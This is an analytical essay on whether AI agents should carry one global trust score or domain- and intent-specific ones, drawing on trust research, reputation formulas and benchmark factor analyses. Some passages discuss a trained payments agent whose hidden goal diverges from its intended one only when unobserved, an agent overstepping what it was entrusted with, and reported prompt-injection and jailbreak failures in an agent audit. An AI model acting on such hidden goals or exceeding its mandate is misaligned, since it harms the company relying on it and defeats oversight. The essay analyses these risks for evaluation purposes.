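# One trust score or several: domain-specific and intent-specific trust in AI agents

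## What it means to trust an AI agent

A trust score for an AI agent is a number that represents how much people can rely on the agent. Credit scores and seller ratings similarly summarize the history of a borrower or shop in one number, so that a stranger can quickly decide whether to trust them. A global score is one that covers every kind of task.

Suppose a company is choosing an agent to pay its suppliers, and one candidate has a global score of 4.9 out of 5 from two thousand finished jobs. Nearly all of those jobs were drafting letters, summarising reports and booking travel. In the new role the agent would read invoices, match them to orders and send payments, mostly unsupervised. The score is still some evidence, because an agent that got half its travel bookings wrong would be a risky choice for payments too. But it is little evidence of the agent's competence in this particular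 domain (a class of tasks that call on similar skills), such as whether it can spot a forged invoice. It is even less evidence of the agent's intent, such as what it would do if paying a doubtful invoice were the quickest way to clear the queue.

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks over several steps. The same model with a bank login and new instructions is therefore a different agent, and the earlier agent's record applies to it only in part. Users also have more to judge with an agent than with a chatbot. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to ask whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct. For example, a transfer of the right amount to the right supplier is still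 a failure if the company was disputing the bill.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The definition of trust that best suits this case comes from research on automation such as autopilots and plant controllers. In *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of that research, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because if the company could check every payment beforehand, or reverse any payment at no cost, it would hardly need trust.

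Reliance is letting the agent do the task. Lee and See place trust in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust the payments agent but use it because the manager said so. The damage comes from relying on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

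Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the agent: it is whatever makes the agent deserve trust, whether or not anyone has noticed. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) drew this distinction early and clearly, but it defined trust itself as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. A willingness is different from an attitude, and researchers have caused a fair amount of confusion by using "trust" for both.

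*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) treats trust as an attitude that comes before the willingness to rely on a system. A person forms an opinion of how things will go with the system's help, weighs it against how things will go without that help (which the paper calls perceived risk), and ends up willing or unwilling to rely on it. A driver can therefore think well of a navigation system and still take the usual road to work. A company can also judge an agent accurately but underrate its own bookkeeper, and so hand the agent payments that the bookkeeper should have kept.

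Whether to trust an agent also depends on the stakes. If an agent errs once in two hundred jobs, its mistakes cost an average of 50 pence a job when each one means a £100 rebooking, and £100 a job when each one means a lost transfer of £20,000. So even with a perfectly accurate reliability score, the company would still have to decide whether to use the agent for a given job.

Mayer and colleagues also argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. A person may also behave predictably well only because of strong controls, and may be a bad risk without them. This matters for scores because a long run of correct jobs shows that an agent is predictable under the conditions of those jobs, which is useful but less than the company needs to know.

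### Performance, process and purpose

John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, proposed in 1992 that trust in automation has three bases. Lee and See built their review around these three bases.

*Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and able it is. For the payments agent, this might be the share of its last 500 invoices that it paid correctly. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. For example, the agent might compare the bank details on an invoice with those on file, or it might go by the letterhead. *Purpose* is why the automation exists. Lee and See define it as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended.

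These match three qualities that Mayer and colleagues had found throughout the literature on trust between people. Performance corresponds to ability, the skills that give someone influence in a specific domain, so a gifted analyst may deserve trust with the analysis but none with the first call to an important customer. Process corresponds to integrity, which means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who sticks faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense, unless the truster shares the principle. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, which means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than one's own gain.

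The fit is loose in places. Integrity is a moral quality and a payment-matching routine has no morals, but in both cases the truster is judging the character of the thing that acts rather than its single actions. Lee and See sorted every item from fourteen earlier lists of what trust depends on under performance, process or purpose, but some items could have gone elsewhere. For example, they put "reliability" from one list under performance, while Mayer and colleagues thought that a lack of it would count against a person's integrity. There is some evidence that people do tell the bases apart. In the pasteurisation study, changes in how well the plant ran showed up more in ratings of its performance than in ratings of process or purpose, and the rating of process responded most to whether a fault was present. That evidence comes from only one simulated plant, though, with ratings on three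 questionnaire scales.

The more important claim for a global score is that ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with an employee looking for a mentor. A manager who knows the company thoroughly and is scrupulously honest may still have no particular attachment to the employee, so it would be unwise for the employee to confess mistakes to that manager. A manager who means well but doesn't know who ought to hear what can accidentally do serious harm to the employee's career. Averaging the three qualities hides these differences. Marks of 9, 9 and 3 average 7, as do marks of 7, 7 and 7, so someone who sees only the average can't tell whether one quality scored low, or which one.

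People seldom have evidence on all three bases, so they infer the missing ones. Someone who sees 500 correct payments (performance) concludes that the agent must be checking bank details (process). Someone who learns that it has a check against duplicate payments (process) concludes that its makers set out to protect the payer (purpose). People also reason from purpose to process and performance. A maker of accounting software presumably built in sound methods, and sound methods presumably give good results. Early on, a stated purpose may be the only evidence available. Lee and See cite a study by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high purpose-based trust, before they had much experience of using it. Trust between couples tends to develop in the opposite order, from predictability to faith.

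Any of these inferences can be wrong. An agent that never checks bank details would also make five hundred correct payments if nobody sent it a forged invoice. Trust falls when an inference conflicts with what people later observe, or when the bases of trust conflict with one another. Lee and See give the example of a mismatch between a manager's stated intentions and actions, which is particularly damaging.

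This is also why trust on a single basis tends to be fragile. A company that knows only an agent's success rate can't tell whether its first serious error is a fluke, the result of a bad method that had been lucky so far, or a sign that the agent is pursuing a different goal. If the company also knew something about the agent's process, it might trace the error to a smudged digit on a scanned page, fix the scanner and keep using the agent. Lee and See base this point on research about people, including couples, whose trust survives better when it rests on an understanding of motives than on reliable behaviour alone. They use it to explain why trust in automation is sometimes robust and sometimes not, which seems plausible but is an extrapolation. Trust based on a rating that counts only finished jobs is fragile in the same way, because readers can only infer the agent's process and purpose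 from its performance.

### When trust fits the agent

Lee and See define terms for how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, and these terms are also useful for judging trust scores.

*Calibration* is whether the level of trust matches the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent pays 90 invoices in 100 correctly. A company that treats the figure as 99 is overtrusting the agent and is likely to misuse it, while distrust, such as treating the figure as 60, leaves a decent agent unused. *Resolution* is how sharply trust distinguishes better agents from worse ones. If one agent is right 80 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, but users rate them 4.7 and 4.8, resolution is poor because the ratings barely reflect a large difference in competence.

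*Functional specificity* is how far a person's trust tracks separate functions of a system, as opposed to the system as a whole. Say the agent matches 99 per cent of invoices to the right order but gets only 61 per cent of currency conversions right, and does equal amounts of each. Its overall figure is 80 per cent. A company whose trust stands at 80 is perfectly calibrated to the agent as a whole and wrong about everything the agent does: 19 points too trusting on conversions, 19 points too wary on matching. Good calibration on average can live quite happily with this. Curing it takes information about each function, which costs more to collect and more to read than a single number does, and that cost is a respectable argument for the single number. (Whether people given such information really form separate attitudes is a question for experiments; operators of simulated plants did so for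 separate controllers.)

*Temporal specificity* is how quickly trust follows changes in what the system can do. If the developer swaps the underlying model on Monday and conversions get worse, does the company's trust drop on Tuesday or in the spring? Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the way operators' trust changes after a fault. The simplest equation of that kind is

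τ · dT/dt = C − T

where T is trust, C is the system's actual competence on the same scale, and τ (the time constant) sets the pace. If competence falls suddenly, the surplus of trust shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ). With a time constant of ten working days, about 37 per cent of the surplus is still there after ten days, and about 14 per cent after twenty. A model of this type accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. An average over an agent's whole history has a worse lag than that, and the lag grows: after two thousand good jobs, twenty bad ones barely move it.

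### Purpose when nobody wrote the goals

So far an AI agent looks like one more piece of automation. Purpose is where the comparison breaks down.

Lee and See saw that benevolence does not apply easily to machines, because automation "lacks intentionality". But automation has a designer, and it embodies the designer's intentions. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain that purpose became a proxy for what people think of the designer. This proxy works well for a pump controller that opens a valve at 72 degrees because an engineer chose that temperature.

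Developers train an AI agent rather than writing its goals directly. They choose training data, grade the model's behaviour and adjust the model until the grades improve. The result is a system whose behaviour did well on the grading. Suppose the developers wanted an agent that pays what the company owes, but the grading rewarded invoices cleared without complaint. Those two goals call for the same action on almost every invoice. On a forged invoice that nobody will notice for months, however, the first goal calls for refusing payment and the second for paying. Even if the developers were honest and documented their intentions well, that would not show which goal the agent's behaviour serves.

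A smaller problem is that the test excludes almost no use of a general-purpose agent. The designers intend such an agent for nearly anything a customer might want done on a computer, so almost any use falls "within the realm of the designers' intent".

The designer's purpose and the agent's own goals therefore need separate names. Here, *intent* means the goals that an agent's behaviour serves, including goals that show only under some conditions. The definition does not depend on whether the agent is conscious. One can look for a goal by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome the agent still brings about. If an agent's usual route to an outcome is blocked and it repeatedly finds other routes, that outcome is a goal. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, though a very simple one. The behaviour observed so far usually fits several goals, so a statement about intent is always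 a hypothesis about situations that have not come up yet. *Intent-specific trust* is trust that an agent will pursue the stated goal, and no conflicting one, in a given kind of situation.

### Trusting an agent, or trusting it to do something

Some philosophers would object to calling any of this trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, would have been disappointed if he had slept in, but not betrayed. By that standard, people can rely on an agent without good will, as they rely on a clock, but they can't trust it. Other accounts are less strict. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on, but that "agents,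 natural or artificial", can be trusted. Lee and See's definition requires neither good will nor commitment. It is closest to what Paul Faulkner, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, calls predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that things will turn out as hoped. The payments decision doesn't depend on which of these accounts is right.

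The same philosophers also disagree about whether trust is a relation of three terms, in which A trusts B to do X, or whether A can simply trust B. This dispute matters more because it concerns whether a global score measures anything basic.

Most of the literature takes the three-term side. People trust a neighbour to water the plants and would not dream of leaving their daughter with him. Russell Hardin and Hawley both analyse trust as trust to do some particular thing. Baier's version is slightly different, and for AI agents it may be the most useful of all: A trusts B *with* some valued thing C. She admits that in some cases one has to strain to say what C is. In return, the formula explains a kind of failure that has nothing to do with incompetence or ill will. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however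 kindly he meant it. He took charge of more than the parents had entrusted to him. A payments agent that started renegotiating suppliers' contracts to save the company money would be doing the same. (With software, the company can also limit C directly, for instance through unforgeable permission tokens.)

Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton object that trust may be more like love or friendship. Hardly anyone thinks that Antony's love for Cleopatra is a matter of loving her *for* this or that, and they suggest that trusting a person doesn't break down into trusting the person to do things either. Faulkner also holds that "X trusts Y" is more fundamental than "X trusts Y to do something", partly because an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Defenders of the three-term view can reply that trust isn't like love. They can also try to build the general attitude out of the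 particular ones, as Hawley does when she defines simply trusting people as relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. *Trust within Limits* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the basic form is "X trusts Y in domain D".

For competence, the three-term view (or the domain view) looks clearly right. Being good at tasks in general just means being good at many particular tasks, so an overall competence score depends on which tasks it includes. Intent is harder. One of the lists that Lee and See sorted, by the organisational researchers Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth, has only two items, *context-specific* reliability and *generalised* value congruence. The adjectives suggest that skill is tied to a context while a person's values stay the same across contexts, and people act on this assumption in everyday life. For example, an employee caught forging a travel receipt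 would lose access to the company safe, even though filing expenses and looking after a safe take quite different skills.

That gives some support to applying the two-term view, and with it a global score, to AI agents, but only as a reason to withhold trust. Evidence that an agent falsified a travel claim would be a good reason to keep it away from the company's payments. Finding no such evidence in two thousand letters and bookings is a much weaker reason to give it access, because a trained agent may have goals that affect its behavior only when it can move money.

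## How a single trust score is calculated and what it leaves out

A trust score is one number calculated from a record of events, such as invoices an agent paid correctly, bookings it got wrong and ratings its customers left. Several rules for calculating it are in common use, and they discard different information from the record.

### Success rates and the mix of tasks

The simplest rule is the success rate. If an agent has r successes and s failures,

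score = r / (r + s)

Suppose two agents have each done the same thousand jobs.

| | Summaries | Calendar tasks | Payments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 891 of 900 (99%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 97.9% |
| Agent B | 855 of 900 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 95.0% |

A company that chooses a payments agent by overall score will pick A, which got eight of twenty payments wrong, over B, which got one wrong. A would still have the higher score, at 96.7 per cent, even if it had failed all twenty payments.

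This happens because an overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates in each domain:

score = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + m₃p₃

where p is the success rate in a domain and m is that domain's share of the record. Payments make up 2 per cent of A's record, so they have a weight of 0.02. If half the tasks were payments and half were summaries, A's score would be 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 = 79.5 per cent, and B's would still be 95. Neither agent has changed. With only those two kinds of task, A leads as long as payments are less than about a tenth of the work.

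A success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the work it did. Comparing two agents' rates is fair if they did similar work, which is unlikely in a marketplace where agents can pick their jobs. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives an example from programming. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, but no security audits. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks, with 88 per cent success, but has also done 30 security audits, 85 per cent of which passed expert review. With a single score, the next security audit would probably go to the first agent.

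When customers leave ratings, the equivalent rule is to take the mean. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, works this way, but whoever requests the mean chooses which raters and topic tags to include, so the same agent can have a different score for each selection (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). A mean also doesn't show how many ratings went into it. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent over a trust threshold of 90 on every blockchain in a recent measurement.

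### Thin records and old records

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule that is more careful with small records:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with one success in one job scores 67 per cent instead of 100, and an agent with seven successes and one failure scores 80. The correction shrinks as an agent does more jobs, so A's score after a thousand jobs is 97.8 per cent, almost the same as before.

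The formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates. An agent with 799 successes and 199 failures also scores 80 per cent, but its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 12 for the agent with eight jobs. The mean alone doesn't show that difference. Likewise, a new agent and one that has failed 500 of 1,000 jobs both score 50 per cent. Jøsang and Ismail chose the mean because they thought the full curve was good for calculation but poor for communicating with people.

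The rule also assumes that each agent has a fixed probability of success, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. That assumption fails if the developer replaces the underlying model or if the agent moves from summaries to payments. Applying the formula separately to each kind of task avoids the second problem. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulation of a labour market for AI agents, does this by keeping a separate Beta record for each agent on each task.

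To deal with change over time, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old evidence by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 each time new evidence arrives. At 1 the whole history counts equally, and at 0 only the latest result counts. A moving average is a simpler way to favour recent events:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses this formula for trust between language models that negotiate. *MiniRep* (2026) uses it for agents that debate the answer to a question, with a weight of 0.15 on the latest result. At that weight, the last twenty results make up about 96 per cent of the score, so the score responds to a sudden change far faster than an average over thousands of jobs would.

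The drawback is that the score also recovers quickly from failures that still matter. Suppose an agent with a score of 98 per cent sends a payment to the wrong account. With the 0.15 weight, its score drops to 83.3 per cent. After ten correct summaries it is back at 96.7 per cent, even though nothing in those summaries shows that its next payment will be any better. The moving average also hides how many jobs an agent has done, so an agent with fifty jobs behind it can have the same score as one with fifty thousand.

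### Ratings from a network

The rules so far treat every rating as equally believable. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from participants who are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake files as real ones.

Each participant i first counts its satisfactory downloads from participant j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then turns these balances into shares:

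cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

This step stops dishonest participants from handing out enormous ratings, because everyone's ratings add up to 1. The global trust in j is then the sum of the shares that others give it, each multiplied by the global trust in the rater:

tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ

The definition is circular, since finding anyone's trust value requires everyone else's. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 participants. A group of cheats could praise one another and keep trust circulating among themselves. To prevent this, the algorithm also gives a fixed fraction of trust in each round to a few participants chosen in advance, such as the network's founders, so the method depends on choosing them well.

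Turning balances into shares hides the difference between a bad record and no record, and it also hides the size of the balances, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a company has a balance of +8 with agent X, +2 with agent Y and −5 with agent Z, and has never dealt with agent W. The shares are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, so Z, which let the company down, gets the same share as W. If the balances with X and Y had been 80 and 20, their shares would still be 0.8 and 0.2. The shares rank agents against each other but don't show whether even the best of them is good enough to pay an invoice.

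In simulations, EigenTrust reduced the number of fake downloads even when up to 70 per cent of participants belonged to a malicious group. But it assumes that participants who supply honest files also give honest ratings, which is plausible when everyone does the same job. Among AI agents, an excellent summariser would gain influence over the ratings of payment agents, even though it may know nothing about them. *TrustFlow* (2026) spreads trust separately by topic for a similar reason. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) is among the papers that keep the single value. It combines that value with a Beta score to decide how much each agent's vote counts when agents review a shared knowledge base.

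### Composite scores: AGTP-TRUST and HCS-25

The remaining rule combines different kinds of evidence. A weighted sum takes several sub-scores S and gives each a weight w:

score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

The trust score is a weighted average of sub-scores, with weights that add up to 1, so high sub-scores can mask a low one. The score also depends on how people choose the weights.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, describes a trust score for a proposed protocol that AI agents would use to deal with one another. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Hood submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and its intended status is only "Informational". The current version, dated 30 October 2026, expires on 3 May 2027. Hood describes the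 score's list of inputs and method of calculation as placeholders.

Under the draft, an agent's score is a number from 0 to 1, and new agents should get something between 0.40 and 0.60. There are five named inputs:

- *provenance*: how well the agent's identity is established
- *attestation*: technical evidence about how the agent was running
- *behavioural history*: for example, how often it exceeded its permissions or budget, and how long it has been in service
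- *peer reputation*: reports from other agents and authorities, which the draft leaves for later
- *compliance*: how well it has followed governance policy

The issuer of a score chooses the formula, as credit bureaus do, so two issuers can legitimately give the same agent different scores. Issuers should publish the inputs and the method, but they don't have to. In Hood's sample record, the inputs other than peer reputation are 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85. Their plain average is 0.825, but the composite is 0.78, and the record doesn't contain enough information to explain the difference. The composite is still the authoritative figure for decisions within the protocol, unless the reader applies its own weights.

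None of the five inputs separates payments from other work. The draft recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when used for a purchase, compared with 24 hours for looking something up. These limits only cover when the score was calculated, so a score that an issuer calculated ten seconds ago can still be based on two thousand summaries and no payments.

HCS-25 is a trust-scoring scheme with a published formula. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* describes it as both a draft method and an open standard. The documentation page, Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25*, is labelled "In progress" because the catalogues of inputs are incomplete. Hiero, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the specification.

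The score is a weighted mean of up to seventeen inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The sample record has four: 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for credibility on a third-party marketplace, 90.1 for checks of the agent's real outputs, and 86 for simple arithmetic. The first three have a default weight of 1 and arithmetic has a weight of 0.5, so the total is

(99.7 + 73.1 + 90.1 + 0.5 × 86) / 3.5 = 87.4

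Anyone can repeat this sum and see how much each input counts. Uptime contributes 28.5 of the 87.4 points, though an agent can be online all month while paying the wrong people. Missing data is a larger problem. According to Hashgraph Online's *Output Verification*, if nobody has checked an agent's outputs, the formula leaves that input out. An agent whose work is poor therefore gets a higher score if nobody checks it. The sample agent would score 86.3 without the input, but 80.9 if a checker had looked at the same share of its work and passed only 60 per cent of it.

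The largest default weight, 6, goes to votes in which people compare two chatbots' answers. Hashgraph Online's *Arena Battles* justifies this on the grounds that the votes are independent human judgements. If the sample record also had a score of 95 from these votes, they would make up 63 per cent of the total weight and raise the score to 92.2. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 (Appendix)* allows each registry to replace the defaults with its own inputs and weights, and suggests counting some missing tests as zero. A registry could fix the problem of unchecked work that way, but its scores would then not be comparable with those of a registry that kept the defaults.

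### AgentAudit and its cap

Hood advises against a plain average for AGTP-TRUST, arguing that a low score for provenance or attestation should dominate the total however good the other inputs are. *AgentAudit* has such a rule. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) developed this open-source research framework in an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It is not an official standard, and they have not yet calibrated its weights against evidence.

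AgentAudit examines the record of everything an agent did during a test and gives ten scores from 0 to 100. The two scores with the largest weights, 0.15 each, measure whether the user's instruction survived intact and whether the tools returned correct results. Planning, choice of tools, use of tools and alignment (here, the quality of the agent's reasoning about harmful requests) have weights of 0.10 each. Memory, security and faithfulness to what the tools returned have weights of 0.08 each. Execution integrity, which measures whether the agent kept to the expected steps, has a weight of 0.06.

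With these weights, an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get a total of 92. The cap prevents this by limiting the total to 30 if security, faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. This agent therefore gets 30, so someone who sees only the total knows that something is seriously wrong.

The cap doesn't apply to every low score. If the agent's security score were 30 instead of 29.9, the cap would not apply and the total would be 94.4. An agent with 0 for alignment and 100 for everything else would get 90, because alignment is not one of the three scores that trigger the cap. Such extreme profiles are unlikely, since one failure would usually lower other scores too.

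A more practical problem is that AgentAudit's average over tasks can hide failures that the cap makes obvious, just as A's summaries hid its payments. Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 hit the cap twice, once on an email containing hidden instructions and once on an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. It averaged 95.0 on the other seven, so its overall score was still 80.6.

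The two capped results both scored 30 but were different kinds of failure. AgentAudit classified GPT-5's response to the email as safe only through incompetence, while in the other case it judged that the model had understood a harmful request and carried it out. These labels may be unreliable, because AgentAudit also labelled GPT-5 as complying with a malicious instruction on a trip-planning task that was meant to be harmless. Each model did each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5, which came first, also judged all the results. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the models, but the average hides a capped score whether or not the ranking is right.

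*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts a result as trusted only if it passes all four of the paper's checks. Because the method doesn't average the checks, success on one can't make up for failing another.

### The case for one number

If a company's work has the same mix of tasks as the agent's record, and every error costs the same, the overall success rate is the number it needs. Over a thousand such jobs, A would make 21 errors and B would make 50, so A is the better choice. B becomes cheaper only when a payment error costs more than about five times as much as any other error. A single score can still work in that case if it reflects the stakes. Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback on valuable transactions to count for more. If each payment counted as much as fifty other jobs, A would score 79.1 per cent and B would still score 95 per cent.

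A single number also makes agents easier to compare. Nag and colleagues combine their ten scores because comparing all ten across many agents is difficult. If one agent is better on six scores and another on four, a buyer has to decide how much each score matters, if only implicitly. With a published formula, people can at least criticize the weights, and buyers don't have to choose their own.

Thresholds are also easy to apply. Hood gives the example of accepting requests from agents above a certain score and sending the rest to a person for review. Software can do this instantly for thousands of agents and require a higher score when more is at stake. But a higher threshold doesn't supply the missing evidence about payments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent with a high overall reputation may not meet the trust level a particular high-stakes task requires.

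A visible score also puts pressure on developers, because a low one loses them customers. Jøsang and Ismail see this incentive for good behaviour as one of the main purposes of a reputation system. But developers will work on whatever moves the score. Raising A's success rate on payments from 60 to 95 per cent would add 0.7 points to its overall score, while raising its success rate on summaries from 99 to 99.8 per cent would add slightly more. People can also build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had earned good ratings by making honest sales and by praising each other.

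Finally, a single score is less noisy because it uses all the evidence. A's overall rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Its rate for payments, based on twenty jobs, has a standard error of 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. A company might reasonably prefer the precise overall rate to the imprecise payments rate, provided that agents that are good at other tasks also tend to be good at payments.

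## How well one score predicts competence in different domains

AI models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions or a hundred programming jobs. Researchers have tested hundreds of models on many of the same benchmarks, so they can check whether a model's rank on one predicts its rank on the rest.

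Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a selection from its public database. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test does. Some pairs of benchmarks may have shared as few as five models, so the individual correlations are rough.

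### The general factor

Two statistical methods measure how much the benchmarks have in common. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. With twelve benchmarks, this sum would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they all separated the models in exactly the same way.

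*Factor analysis* assumes that each score has two sources, one that the benchmarks share and one peculiar to the benchmark:

zⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here zⱼ is a model's score on benchmark j, in standard deviations from the average, and f is the model's level on a hidden factor. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the benchmark reflects that factor, and eⱼ is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations in the table, the analyst adds a second.

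*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied both methods to a public leaderboard from July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks, from graduate science questions to banking tasks, and 421 configurations, each a single model at a single reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79.4 per cent of the variation. Zhu also analysed random tables of the same size, and only the first component of the real data was larger than chance would produce.

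Much of this pattern arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. A company usually chooses between models released within the same few months, so the part of the factor explained by release date does little to help it choose.

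The smaller components may still be useful even when the first one is large. To test this, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three separate factors. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The largest reduction of the four, 0.056, was on a test of banking workflows, which is the closest of the twelve benchmarks to paying invoices, but its interval is wide (0.008 to 0.103).

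This result depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried two tree learners, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. The three factors then did worse than the plain average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu relies more on the linear result because the linear methods predicted the hidden scores better. Still, the reversal is much larger than the gain, which suggests that with only 96 models, extra dimensions can add more noise than information.

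Even at 77 per cent, predictions from the average can be far off. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that the average places exactly in the middle has a 95 per cent chance of falling between about the 18th and 82nd percentiles on the hidden benchmark.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

A plain average only works if every model has taken the same tests, and most have not. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Suppose model X has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and model Y has taken 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is better, and their other scores then show whether benchmark 1 or benchmark 3 is harder. A model gets a higher index score for doing well on harder benchmarks.

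The method comes from school testing, where pupils often sit different papers. It fits an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's general competence, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure adjusts all the values of C, D and a together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model whose competence equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and one for which a(C − D) is 2 should score 88 per cent.

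Each model has only one score, C. If a model is far better at mathematics than at understanding video, the formula can't represent that difference, which appears only as a poor fit on some benchmarks. The fit is usually good, and Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks, though the correlation for one benchmark was only 0.46. The fit is good partly because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

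### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, well below Zhu's 79.4 per cent. Epoch AI's table was more varied, with tests of video understanding and computer games, and the analysis filled its many gaps with estimates from similar models. The size of the general factor therefore depends partly on which benchmarks and models are in the table.

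The second component was high for models that did well at office tasks and computer use, and low for models that did well at video and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This component was only slightly larger than chance would produce, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

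The general factor has two possible explanations. In what the post calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

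In the deep world, a company that wants to hire a payments agent can treat two thousand good letters and bookings as evidence that the agent will handle payments well. In the contingent world, they are mainly evidence that the agent's developer invests in many things, and they could mislead the company about any task the developer had no reason to work on, such as spotting forged invoices in one industry's unusual format. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such a gap, because people mostly build them for tasks that developers and customers already care about.

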